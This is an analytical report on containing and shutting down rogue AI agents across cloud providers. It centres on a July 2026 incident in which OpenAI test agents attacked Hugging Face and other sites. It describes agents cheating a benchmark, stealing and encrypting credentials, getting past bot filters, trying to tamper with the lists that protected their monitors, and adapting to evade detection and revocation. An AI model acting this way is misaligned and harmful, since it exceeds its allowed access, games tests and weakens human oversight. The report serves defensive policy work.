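OpenAI had repaired the service but left the agents with the same reason to misuse it. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such a task could pass only by cheating. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

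OpenAI had also trained the research model while agents were already using the package service to communicate and reach the internet. Revoking credentials on 5 July ended the existing agents' access, but OpenAI then started new agents that could find similar workarounds.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it is easier to design monitoring that catches an incident you already know about. Staff had an alert on 27 June, so the new rule on pausing may matter more than the better monitoring.

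### How many agents took part

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and records.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them joined a message board that agents had set up inside the package service, and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

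The group was hard to disrupt by stopping individual agents, because anything an agent had posted to the message board was still available to the others. The agents also regularly lost their working environments and learned to recover. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes Hugging Face's account, in which the agents began each new environment with nothing, rebuilt their tools and reconnected to their message channels.

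Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified. METR doesn't know why, but the effect was much like that of a partial shutdown. Hugging Face recovered records of 7,677 actions from 11 July, 3,892 from 12 July and 1,130 from 13 July, according to noze.

The drop may overstate the effect of losing the coordinators. Redwood Research and METR say the agents had also found little at Hugging Face that helped them cheat, and the last day's count covers only about 14 hours. The remaining agents still downloaded some of Hugging Face's private source code early on 13 July.

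### How Hugging Face got them out

The agents first got a Hugging Face server to expose its credentials at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. That afternoon they began running their own commands. They went from controlling a single worker (a program that processes data) to having administrator access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face's security tools had picked up signs of the intrusion, but noze reports that the alerts did not get a high enough priority and nobody connected them in time. On 13 July the security team cut the agents' network access. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 that day.

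Hugging Face then fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution. These measures removed the agents from its systems but could not stop them, because they were running at OpenAI.

Working out which credentials to revoke was difficult because the agents had encrypted much of what they took. A simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest by decoding the agents' data. If the company had revoked only the credentials it could see in the logs, many of the others could have kept working.

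Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and did in hours what would usually take days. A cloud provider investigating a rogue agent could have the same problem, so it would help to have an open-weight model ready.

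The agents sent instructions and stolen data through ordinary public websites, including Hugging Face itself. A provider that checked only for traffic to known criminal servers would probably have missed this. According to skybrian's excerpts, the agents switched to another channel when one was blocked, and the few steps that worked were hidden among thousands that failed.

### The outside machine at Modal

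From 9 July, the agents used a customer's machine at Modal as a base outside OpenAI. Modal is a cloud company that rents out isolated environments for running code. Its technology chief said the customer had let anyone on the internet run code on the machine without logging in, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

Modal says the agents stayed inside that customer's environment and did not affect other customers. OpenAI says the same, but adds that the agents exploited the customer's application to gain full control within the environment. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face updated its account on 29 July to clarify that the agents had not hacked Modal itself.

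This was hard for a cloud provider to notice. The agents did not need to open an account or order a machine with stolen credentials, and the customer had designed the application to run code from strangers, so unfamiliar programs were normal. Unusual outgoing traffic might have been a better clue, and Modal now advises customers to limit which outside addresses such a machine can reach.

Modal could have stopped the machine, but it hasn't said whether it did. Its statement gives no shutdown time and doesn't name anyone who shut the machine down. In an account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says it recovered some of the agents' logs from the machine "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion", but not that it turned the machine off.

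The records suggest that the machine at Modal was still in use on 13 July. Hugging Face's team ended the intrusion by cutting network access, which would have worked whether or not the machine was still running. If it was still running, the agents could have kept using it against other targets until OpenAI stopped them on 19 July. The public statements don't rule this out.

Establishing which outside parties had been involved also took time. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July, more than two weeks after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face corrected its account of the third parties involved. Hugging Face now says that OpenAI ran the ExploitGym test on its own infrastructure and that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in operating the test environment.

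### How OpenAI stopped the agents

The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came at 12:03 on 19 July and was about its own systems, not Hugging Face's. Responders began stopping the active test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the machines that the package service ran on.

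These agents used a different research model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage. This didn't require any of the earlier agents to be running, so a provider that stops every copy of an agent also has to check what the copies stored.

Ending the test runs stopped the agents but left some of their changes in place. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also blocked the test from starting again and initially cut off all outgoing network access from that research environment.

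OpenAI took longer to shut down the models themselves. It reported that all work using the research model's family had stopped by 23 July, and that it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. It then found another version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July. None of these versions was hiding, and OpenAI owned the computers they ran on, yet it took ten days from the alert to find the last one.

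The UK government's AI Security Institute dealt with a similar problem much faster that month. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July. Agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. The institute said it contained the incident within about an hour. Like OpenAI, it was running the test itself, so it could act without first persuading another company.

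### Who could have stopped what

| Company | What it could stop | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All the agents, by ending the test or turning off the models | Other people's use of any credentials the agents had published |
| Hugging Face | Access to its own machines, data and credentials | The agents, or their machine at Modal |
| Modal | The outside machine | The agents, or their use of other services |

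The agents also used accounts at other services, whose owners could have locked them out. In a July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) listed four such accounts, each on a different service. The agents used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read information from the other two.

OpenAI had by far the most power to stop the agents because their models ran entirely on its computers. Nobody has reported that the agents copied any model's weights to an outside machine. They did run code on 41 of Hugging Face's workers, and noze describes a group of their programs that ran on eleven machines and kept restarting itself. But these programs mostly fetched commands and returned results, so they could have done little without the agents.

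The agents at OpenAI therefore resembled light agents that call a hosted model. If they had carried their own weights, stopping the test would not have stopped any copies on other companies' machines. Hugging Face could still have revoked credentials and rebuilt its systems, but might have had to do so repeatedly.

The agents seem to have been trying to pass a test, not to avoid being shut down. METR found that many had looked for ways to falsify their own records, but in the cases it saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. An agent trying to keep running might also hide from its operators.

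### Why it took a week to identify the agents

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not which model they used or who was running them, so it could not ask the right company to turn them off. OpenAI controlled the agents but didn't know what they had done at Hugging Face.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later it called again about some Hugging Face credentials it had found among its agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and an outside account that the agents had used for storage.

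Comparing these records linked the two investigations on the same day. OpenAI published its first statement on 21 July. An earlier comparison might have identified the agents sooner, but neither company knew that the other had the missing evidence. The delay did little further harm to Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out, but it gave the agents six more days to work inside OpenAI's systems.

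### The Australian government website

OpenAI's agents had also got into an Australian government website in June, before the Hugging Face attack. They were answering questions about Australia for another internal test. When public sources did not have the answers, the agents started looking for private data.

*Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the nonprofit Transluce's finding that Cloudflare, which filters traffic to websites, blocked two of the agents' attempts. The agents then moved to a server where developers tested changes to the site and got past its bot filters. They downloaded unpublished health statistics but no patient data.

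Cloudflare blocked two of the agents' attempts to get into the website, but they got in through a test server that lacked the same protection. Protecting that server too might have stopped the agents, or at least forced them to look for another way in. It would not have stopped them from trying, since only OpenAI could end the test. Someone who had seen the two blocked attempts as a warning could also have checked the rest of the site.

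EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the portal access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to Services Australia to 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI admitted it should have done more to notify the government promptly, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

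The government may also have caused some of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra. However, the government could not have started responding until it knew about the breach.

Transluce linked OpenAI's agents to a similar attack on Data USA, a site that presents public statistics. It also found that agents had scanned a University of New Mexico digital library for weaknesses after failing to download a file. In late September it was still unclear who had run those agents, so the university would not have known which company to ask to stop them.

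## Would these measures hold against an agent that adapts?

The measures described so far can stop a careless agent. An agent that learns from each shutdown is harder to stop, because it can change how it copies itself, where it runs and how much attention it attracts. But most of these changes make it slower, less capable or more expensive to run. It will survive only if it still makes copies faster than defenders remove them.

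### Copying against removal

Suppose each running copy starts b new copies a day. Defenders remove copies at a rate d, which is one divided by the average survival time in days. The population then grows at a rate of b − d. If each copy starts a new one every two days on average, b is 0.5, and the outcome depends on survival time:

- One day: 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the population halves every 1.4 days
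- Two days: 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so it stays the same size
- Three days: 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17, so it doubles every 4.2 days

This agent copies itself much more slowly than the one in the earlier five-hour example, because outside a laboratory it would have to spend time finding suitable machines. Even so, a small difference in how long copies survive determines whether their number grows or shrinks. Over two weeks, 1,000 copies would fall to about one if copies survived for one day, but would grow to 10,000 if they survived for three.

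Now suppose some providers are slower than others. Of the new copies, 80% land at fast providers and survive for one day, while 20% land at slow providers and survive for ten. The average copy makes 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 1.4 new copies, so the population grows, doubling about every 11 days. At any moment, about 62% of the running copies are at the slow providers.

Further effort by the fast providers would achieve little. Even if they removed every copy instantly, each copy would still average 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 successor through the slow providers, enough to keep the population steady. Cutting survival at the slow providers from ten days to five would work better, because each copy would then average 0.9 successors and the population would shrink, although it would take about 23 days to halve.

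An agent could undo this improvement by choosing its machines differently. If slightly more than 25% of its copies went to the slow providers, the population would grow again. This might happen without planning, because copies at slow providers live longer and leave more successors. If new copies tend to use the same provider as the copy that started them, the slow providers' share will rise. With b at 0.5, the measures are safe against this only if every provider the agent can reach removes copies in less than two days on average.

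### Where the model fails

The model uses averages, but chance matters when there are few copies. With three-day survival, a single copy's line has a two-in-three chance of dying out, even though the average population grows. With ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is under 2%. Removing the first few copies is therefore worth a lot of effort.

The model also assumes an unlimited supply of machines. In reality, defenders would benefit because growth would slow as suitable machines ran out, and because a large population would probably attract more attention than a small one.

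Other omissions favour the agent. A copy that is stored but not running makes no new copies, but nobody is likely to notice it, and it can restart after everyone thinks the outbreak is over. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of such a "shadow population" of agents whose owner believes it has shut them down.

A cleaned agent can also be infected again if the attack spreads through messages between legitimate agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) models such an attack and assumes that each agent talks to five others per cycle. With the most easily infected model tested, 84% of attempts succeeded, so one infected agent would at first infect 4.2 others per cycle. Cleaning half of the infected agents every cycle would not stop the spread, because each would still be infected for two cycles on average and infect about eight others.

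The paper calls that 4.2 "R0", but the figure leaves out the cleaning rate. An attack in which each infected agent infected 0.5 others per cycle would look harmless by this measure. But if operators cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle, as in the paper's baseline, each agent would stay infected for an average of 20 cycles and infect about ten others.

### When a larger population is more capable

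Treating b as fixed also assumes that copies work alone. The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) worked out in *Ecology of AI Agents* how such cooperation could affect growth.

In the model, the whole population works together on one attempt to get more machines. If the attempt succeeds, the population adds κ new agents per existing agent. The population loses a fraction μ of its agents each round, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It grows only if the chance of success is above μ ÷ κ. If success would double the population and defenders remove 20% each round, the break-even chance of success is 20%.

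The chance of success rises with the number of agents, because they can divide up the search for a way in. Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, and each doubling of the population cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 2.4%. The population that just breaks even is then:

16 × (0.9 ÷ 0.8)^(1 ÷ 0.035) ≈ 463 agents

A group of 400 agents would shrink and a group of 500 would grow, even though the agents in both were equally capable. If a small outbreak died out, a provider could therefore not conclude that a large one would too.

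In the model, providers could also slow the agents by cutting communication among them. If 600 such agents could work only in groups of 50, every group would be below the threshold and would shrink, without anyone having to remove more agents per round than before.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, and the figure of 463 comes from numbers chosen for illustration. They assume that defenders remove the same fraction of agents whatever the size of the population, but defenders might remove a larger fraction of a large, noisy one. Nobody knows whether real agents have such a threshold. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for teams of up to 16.

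### Why a shrinking population can still be dangerous

Copies can differ, and the ones that survive shutdowns go on to reproduce. For a light agent, which calls a hosted model, a change can be as small as a new line in a text file. *Personality self-replicators* argues that defenders might be able to crush such a population early, at least for a while, but that selection could later make it much harder or even impossible to stop.

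Each new copy is another chance for a more successful variant to appear. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) finds that faster spreading can raise this risk even while the population is shrinking. If each copy leaves 0.5 successors on average, a single copy and its descendants will total two on average before the line dies out. At 0.9 successors, they will total ten, giving a dangerous variant five times as many chances to appear. Defenders should therefore aim well below one successor per copy.

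### What adaptation does to each measure

| Measure | How adaptation weakens it | What it costs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by known signatures | Each copy looks different | Very little |
| Detection by resource use | Copies work more slowly | Slower copying |
| Revocation | Copies hold several credentials | More thefts that someone may notice |
| Suspension | Copies spread over many accounts | More identities and payments |
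| Identity checks | Copies use another route or a human helper | Time, money and dependence on other people |

### Detection

Signatures are the weakest defence, because an agent may avoid them without trying. In the copying tests by Air and colleagues, agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy with different files and settings, although nobody had asked for variety. A provider that had studied one copy in detail might not recognise the next.

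An agent can't as easily hide its need for a machine, memory and a model that answers its requests. It can use less of them at a time, and *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* points out that a slower worm is harder to notice but also spreads more slowly. If an agent halves its speed from 0.5 to 0.25 new copies a day, each copy has to survive for more than four days on average, instead of two, for the number of copies to grow. Slowing down helps the agent only if it more than doubles how long its copies survive.

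Even a provider with a poor detector can limit how many resources a new or unusual account can use, which forces the agent to either spread slowly or do something more noticeable. An agent that copies itself once a month may not be caught quickly, but the provider has weeks to find it before it copies itself again.

An agent may also try to interfere with the monitoring. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* reports that agents in the experiment by Guan and colleagues tried to edit a list of off-limits machines, which would have let them attack the researchers' monitoring machines. The attempt failed because the researchers had protected the list. Records that the provider keeps outside the rented machine are similarly hard for an agent to change.

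### Revocation and suspension

Revoking the right credential works as well against an agent that adapts as against a simple one, though one revocation is less likely to be enough. If the agent holds keys from ten customers, it loses a tenth of its access when one customer cancels a key. But each theft adds another customer who might notice and another set of records that could connect the agent's copies.

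An adaptive agent may also treat the first revocation as a warning. Defenders therefore have a reason to find as many copies as they can and then act against all of them at once, as they must when they take over a peer-to-peer botnet. But the copies keep multiplying while defenders search.

Suppose 100 copies are running, each starting an average of 0.5 new ones a day, and the defenders know where 60 of them are. If they remove those 60 immediately, the other 40 will grow back to 100 in less than two days. If the defenders investigate for a day first, the population will grow to about 165. But if they can then remove 95% of it, the eight remaining copies will take five days to grow back to 100.

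Waiting is the better choice here because the investigation finds most of the missing copies. If the investigation had raised the share found only from 60% to 70%, waiting would have left about 49 copies instead of 40. Waiting would also be a poor choice if the agents were doing serious damage. Freezing quotas during the investigation could slow the copying, although the agent might notice the freeze too.

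Suspension removes the most copies when many of them share an account. If 100 copies run in two accounts, two suspensions stop them all. If they run in 50 accounts, the provider has to build 50 cases, some of them involving customers whose accounts were hijacked. But the agent then needs 50 sets of credentials or identities, any of which could lead investigators to the others if the agent reused a payment card, an address or a helper.

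The provider must also be willing to act. It might hesitate to suspend a paying customer only because the customer may not be human. A rule classifying agents without a responsible owner as security risks would give the provider a clearer basis for suspending them.

### Identity checks

An identity check on customers who rent machines slows the agent only on that route. The agent's replication rate, b, is the sum of the new copies each copy makes per day by renting machines, using stolen credentials and breaking in. Suppose each copy makes 0.3 copies a day by renting and 0.1 by each of the other two routes. A perfect identity check would cut b from 0.5 to 0.2, and copies would have to survive for more than five days on average, instead of two, for the population to grow.

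An adaptive agent would try to recover the lost 0.3 by putting the effort into the other routes. It might raise them to, say, 0.15 each, for a total of 0.3. Copies would then need to survive for a little over three days. The check would still have helped, but by less than it first seemed to.

*Root Cause*, an essay on software security, notes that an AI agent doesn't have to buy computing power, because many machines on the internet are partly idle. But breaking into one takes skill, may alert the owner and requires a vulnerability, so renting legally would often be easier for an agent that could do it.

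Payment controls have a similar limit. Banks can block a card fairly easily, but *Personality self-replicators* suggests that agents might move to new cryptocurrency tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. A token is useful only if somebody accepts it, so providers could constrain the agent by refusing obscure tokens or by refusing to serve resellers that accept them.

The essay also suggests looking for security flaws in the software that runs the agents. If every copy uses the same framework, exploiting one flaw could disable them all. But developers are quickly fixing flaws in these frameworks, and an agent might repair its own copy. Exploiting a flaw on a customer's machine would also raise legal questions that stopping the machine does not.

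### How model size limits the agent

An agent that carries its own weights needs a machine with enough memory to hold them. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality. A model with a trillion parameters then needs about 500 GB for its weights, while one with 14 billion needs about 7 GB. Both need extra memory to run.

| Parameters | Weights at four bits each | Hardware that can hold them | Time to copy at one gigabit a second |
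|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 7 GB | A gaming graphics card | 1 minute |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | One data centre chip with 80 GB | 8 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | At least seven such chips, usually a server with eight | 67 minutes |

At the rental prices in the copying tests, a server with eight H100 chips would cost about $480 to $770 a day. Almost all such servers are in data centres, and their owners have good reason to notice unpaid use because they could rent the servers to someone else. A model ten times larger would need at least eight of these servers with fast connections between them, which would be even harder to steal unnoticed.

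A 14-billion-parameter model can run on millions of home and office computers that no cloud provider controls, many of them badly maintained. Removing it from them may take months or years, as it did with Conficker. In the two-group model, these computers would be the slow providers.

An agent that shrinks to a smaller model gains places to hide but loses much of its skill. It can pass on its notes and instructions, but not the ability to carry them out. The smaller model may fail to find a way into the next machine, or may break something and alert the owner. Moving to home computers therefore lowers d, but the loss of skill also lowers b.

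This protection is getting weaker as small models improve. Air and colleagues tested two generations of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The older one never produced a working copy in 25 scored runs, while the newer one did in 4 of 31. Providers should therefore not assume that the smallest model able to copy itself today will remain the smallest.

The agent can avoid shrinking by having its cheap machines send their requests to a few machines with AI chips, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues did. But the whole population then depends on those few machines.

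### The dispute over rogue replication

Well before agents could copy themselves reliably, researchers were arguing about how far such a population could get. In May 2024, Segerie warned in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that the world was approaching "a point of no return", and called for a nonproliferation treaty. The worry was that a population able to adapt could spread again if it survived in just one place.

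Later in 2024 METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of what it called rogue replication. METR found no decisive barrier to agents building up a large population, and thought it would be impractical for the authorities to shut down clusters of machines that the agents had hidden. The analysis's authors disagreed about how likely this scenario was.

Critics of this view doubted that a rogue population could grow large and stay hidden. Agents that spend millions of dollars on computing are in effect a large criminal organisation, and investigators have many ways to find one. The critics accepted that it might be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from spending that money on computing.

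Others replied that chips were too widely available for that. One participant said they had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without any identity check. By the figures above, those 24 chips could run three copies of a trillion-parameter model. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. If the agents worked in separate groups with nothing in common, finding one group would not expose the rest.

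The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Those who thought a complete shutdown would be very hard mostly agreed that governments could keep rogue agents off most of the world's chips. Their opponents mostly claimed that the agents would stay small, not that all of them would disappear. In the model's terms, both sides expected growth to stop at some size above zero. They disagreed more about how much harm the remaining agents would do.

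The participants also disagreed about whether humanity would try to hunt down all autonomous AIs. One put the chance at only about 60%, because agents that left people alone might not seem worth the trouble. That would be a serious problem for the defence, since it is easiest to act before a population of agents has done anything dramatic.

Shutting down servers becomes ineffective only if the agents copy themselves faster than providers remove them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, goes too far when it claims that shutdowns become ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably.

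Competition might also limit the agents. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* argues that a lone rogue agent could not support itself, because any company could start a new AI worker for less than the rogue agent spends to keep running. Crime would not support it either, since established gangs would have their own agents. This argument is strong for an agent that has to pay for its servers, but not for one that runs on stolen machines and needs no income.

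More recent optimists expect owners to protect their chips with the best AI models because the chips are valuable, which would leave rogue agents with only neglected computers. One forecasts that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the world's computing power for running AI models. Even 1% would not be negligible, because 10,000 out of every million H100s could run 1,250 copies of the trillion-parameter model.

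The optimists' argument also depends on people installing the better AI defences. A commenter on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* guessed that a worm could get into at least half of US organisations using weaknesses that are already public.

### What has changed since 2024

The main change is in what agents can do. In 2024 the dispute was largely about future models, but by 2026 agents had copied models between machines in tests and organised themselves in a real attack. They can also work alone for longer. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is still far short of the weeks of work thought necessary for autonomous replication.

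Air and colleagues cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles roughly every four months. Continuing that trend from GPT-5's release in August 2025 would give about 37 hours by December 2026, or roughly a working week. Completing long tasks in a test is easier than surviving for weeks against defenders, but the gap is now much smaller.

AI companies have made replication less important in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. Air and colleagues report that the company reduced this to only a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. A cloud provider therefore cannot assume that a newly released model is unable to copy itself.

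OpenAI and Anthropic are working on faster shutdowns of their own agents. OpenAI wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no human involved, according to Axios. Anthropic is concentrating on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage. Both approaches could catch an agent before it escapes, but neither can stop a copy running on somebody else's machine.

Another commenter on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* put the chance of self-copying AI worms appearing outside the laboratory at 20% by the end of 2026 and 80% by the end of 2027. The commenter expected the worms to hit poorly secured networks and cause about as much trouble as conventional attacks.

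Import AI (2026), a newsletter, suggests that people may have to release their own AI agents to hunt the hostile ones. These defensive agents could respond as fast as the hostile agents. But if they entered machines without the owners' permission, they would be rogue workloads themselves, and a mistake in one could spread just as widely. A cloud provider could get much of the benefit with less risk by running defensive agents only on its own systems, where it already has the authority to isolate a machine.

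## Who could organise a shutdown across many providers?

If copies of a rogue agent are running at five cloud companies, all five have to act to stop them, and nobody can currently order all five to act. Providers can warn each other voluntarily, and courts and governments can give orders to the companies under their jurisdiction. The largest providers have staff on duty to handle such a warning, but some of the smaller ones might not read it in time.

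### What one provider can tell another

Suppose the provider in the design studio case examines an isolated machine and finds the network address of another copy, at a rival cloud company. Public registries show which company holds each block of internet addresses and usually list an email address for reporting abuse. The provider can report the copy there, but anyone can send spam complaints to the same address, and the copy can keep reproducing while the report waits in a queue.

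Small providers often offer little more than a contact address. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, a report from the research company SemiAnalysis, knew of only one neocloud, Together, that pays outsiders who report security flaws. The others published a contact address at most.

Security teams also exchange indicators, which are traces that another company can search for, such as addresses, domain names and file fingerprints. Standard formats let software read them, so a provider can check a new list against its own records within minutes. Much of this exchange happens in information sharing and analysis centres, which are membership groups for particular industries. AI developers have a separate group, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also run the largest clouds and could pass warnings between the two industries.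 A neocloud that only rents out chips would depend on others for these warnings.

The existing channels are weak even for ordinary security flaws. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) examined how companies find, disclose and fix weaknesses in cloud infrastructure, and judged these processes inadequate now that so much AI depends on the cloud.

### What a useful warning would contain

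Hugging Face's public warning in July 2026 said that AI agents had attacked it, but OpenAI recognised the agents as its own only after comparing credentials and addresses. A useful warning gives the recipient something to look up:

- **Addresses with exact times.** Clouds reassign addresses constantly, so an address without a time may point to the wrong customer.
- **File fingerprints, with a note on how distinctive they are.** One taken from the agent's own instructions is far more telling than one taken from the Qwen weights.
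- **The hosted model the agent calls, if any.** The AI company also needs a way to identify the credential, but the warning shouldn't include the credential itself in case it leaks.
- **How the agent restores itself.** The studio's provider would mention the scheduled job, the new user and the stored image.
- **How sure the sender is.** The recipient needs to know whether the activity might be an authorised test.
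- **What to do, and when.** If one provider acts hours before the others, the remaining copies may notice.
- **A phone number that someone answers at night.**

A case in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) shows why fingerprints and speed both matter. During a security exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a software package on the real internet. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems belonging to people unconnected with the exercise. A fingerprint of the package would have helped those people's providers look for it. But Anthropic found this incident and two others only when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs in late July, and the earliest of the three dated from April.

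The institute, a US think tank, also notes that the companies involved in the summer's incidents disclosed very different amounts of detail. It asks what a standard disclosure form should look like.

### The limits on sharing customer data

US law bars cloud companies from disclosing the contents of customers' files except in certain cases, such as when the customer agrees. The rules for other records, such as connection times, can make it easier to warn a competitor than the police. A provider may generally give these records to another company, but needs a legal order or a specific exception, such as a life-threatening emergency, to give them to the government.

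A 2015 US law also protects companies from lawsuits when they share indicators of a cyber threat, if they first remove unrelated personal information. The law expired in September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November, so a provider's lawyers may have to check whether the protection still applies before they approve a warning.

In the EU and the UK, an internet address can count as personal data. Under data protection law, network security is a legitimate reason to share such data, but only as much as that purpose requires.

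These rules still allow a useful warning. The studio's provider could share the fingerprint of the agent's instructions without the file itself, and the address of the other copy without naming the studio. It would find it harder to share payment details or identity documents, which might be the best way to connect accounts that a rogue agent had opened itself.

### Who can order a provider to act

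Providers' contracts usually let them stop a dangerous workload without an order. An order matters when a provider refuses to act, acts too slowly or fears that the customer will sue. The table shows whether each kind of legal power could apply to a workload whose owner nobody can identify.

| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Yes, through warrants for machines and suits against unknown defendants | Usually, through each country's courts | Yes, including injunctions against "persons unknown" |
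| Cybersecurity agencies | No; CISA's emergency directives bind only federal civilian agencies | Partly; national regulators can give larger cloud companies binding instructions | No; the National Cyber Security Centre only advises |
| Sanctions | Doubtful without a foreign person or an owner | No; the lists name people and organisations | No; the lists name people and organisations |
| Emergency powers | Possibly, in war or under threat of war | Depends on the country | Yes, through temporary regulations |

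Courts are the most dependable option, and they have already authorised many botnet takedowns. A lawsuit against an unknown defendant still needs a person to sue, and there may be no such person behind a rogue agent. A warrant avoids that problem because it can describe a machine or an account. But a judge in Virginia can't give orders to a provider that operates only in Kazakhstan.

The EU's main cybersecurity law for important industries, NIS2, lets national regulators tell a cloud company how to prevent or remedy an incident. Because the instructions go to the company, the regulator doesn't need to know who owns the workload. However, the law generally leaves out small cloud companies, which may be the ones that most need instructions.

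A sanction aimed at a rogue agent itself might fail because the agent may not count as property, even though somebody owns the machines it runs on. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for obscuring cryptocurrency payments. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the law the Treasury had used did not allow it to block the service's unchangeable programs, because nobody could own them and they were therefore not property.

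Under a 1934 US law, the president can close communications facilities in war or under threat of war. Whether this covers a cloud data centre is untested. British ministers can make emergency regulations, lasting at most 30 days, when there is a serious threat to, for example, human welfare or national security. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, contains a narrower power to direct regulated companies for national security reasons.

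### The proposed US kill switch

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous AI system. The department would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

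A bipartisan bill would require AI developers to keep a working off switch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. It would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if the company offers them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The off switch would help against an agent that calls a large company's hosted model, but not against one running a downloaded copy of Qwen.

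The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face either, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and it also excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others. Both exclusions might apply to OpenAI's test of an unreleased model.

Three other bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). California's governor has also published recommendations that include emergency shutdown powers. Blocking a model's release is useful before an agent escapes, but after an escape someone still has to stop the machines it is running on.

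### Who has to report an incident

AI companies now have some duties to report a loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside human control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the measures that address loss of control. SB 53 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies that sign the EU code promise to send an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights, and within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

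Those deadlines suit an investigation better than a shutdown. In 15 days, an agent that copies itself every five hours could go through 72 rounds of copying. The Kill Switch Act would also allow 15 days.

Cloud providers mostly don't share these duties unless they also develop AI models, but they have their own duties to report cyber incidents. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, and British rules give cloud companies 72 hours. A 2022 US law sets a 72-hour deadline for critical infrastructure, but the duty begins only once a CISA rule takes effect.

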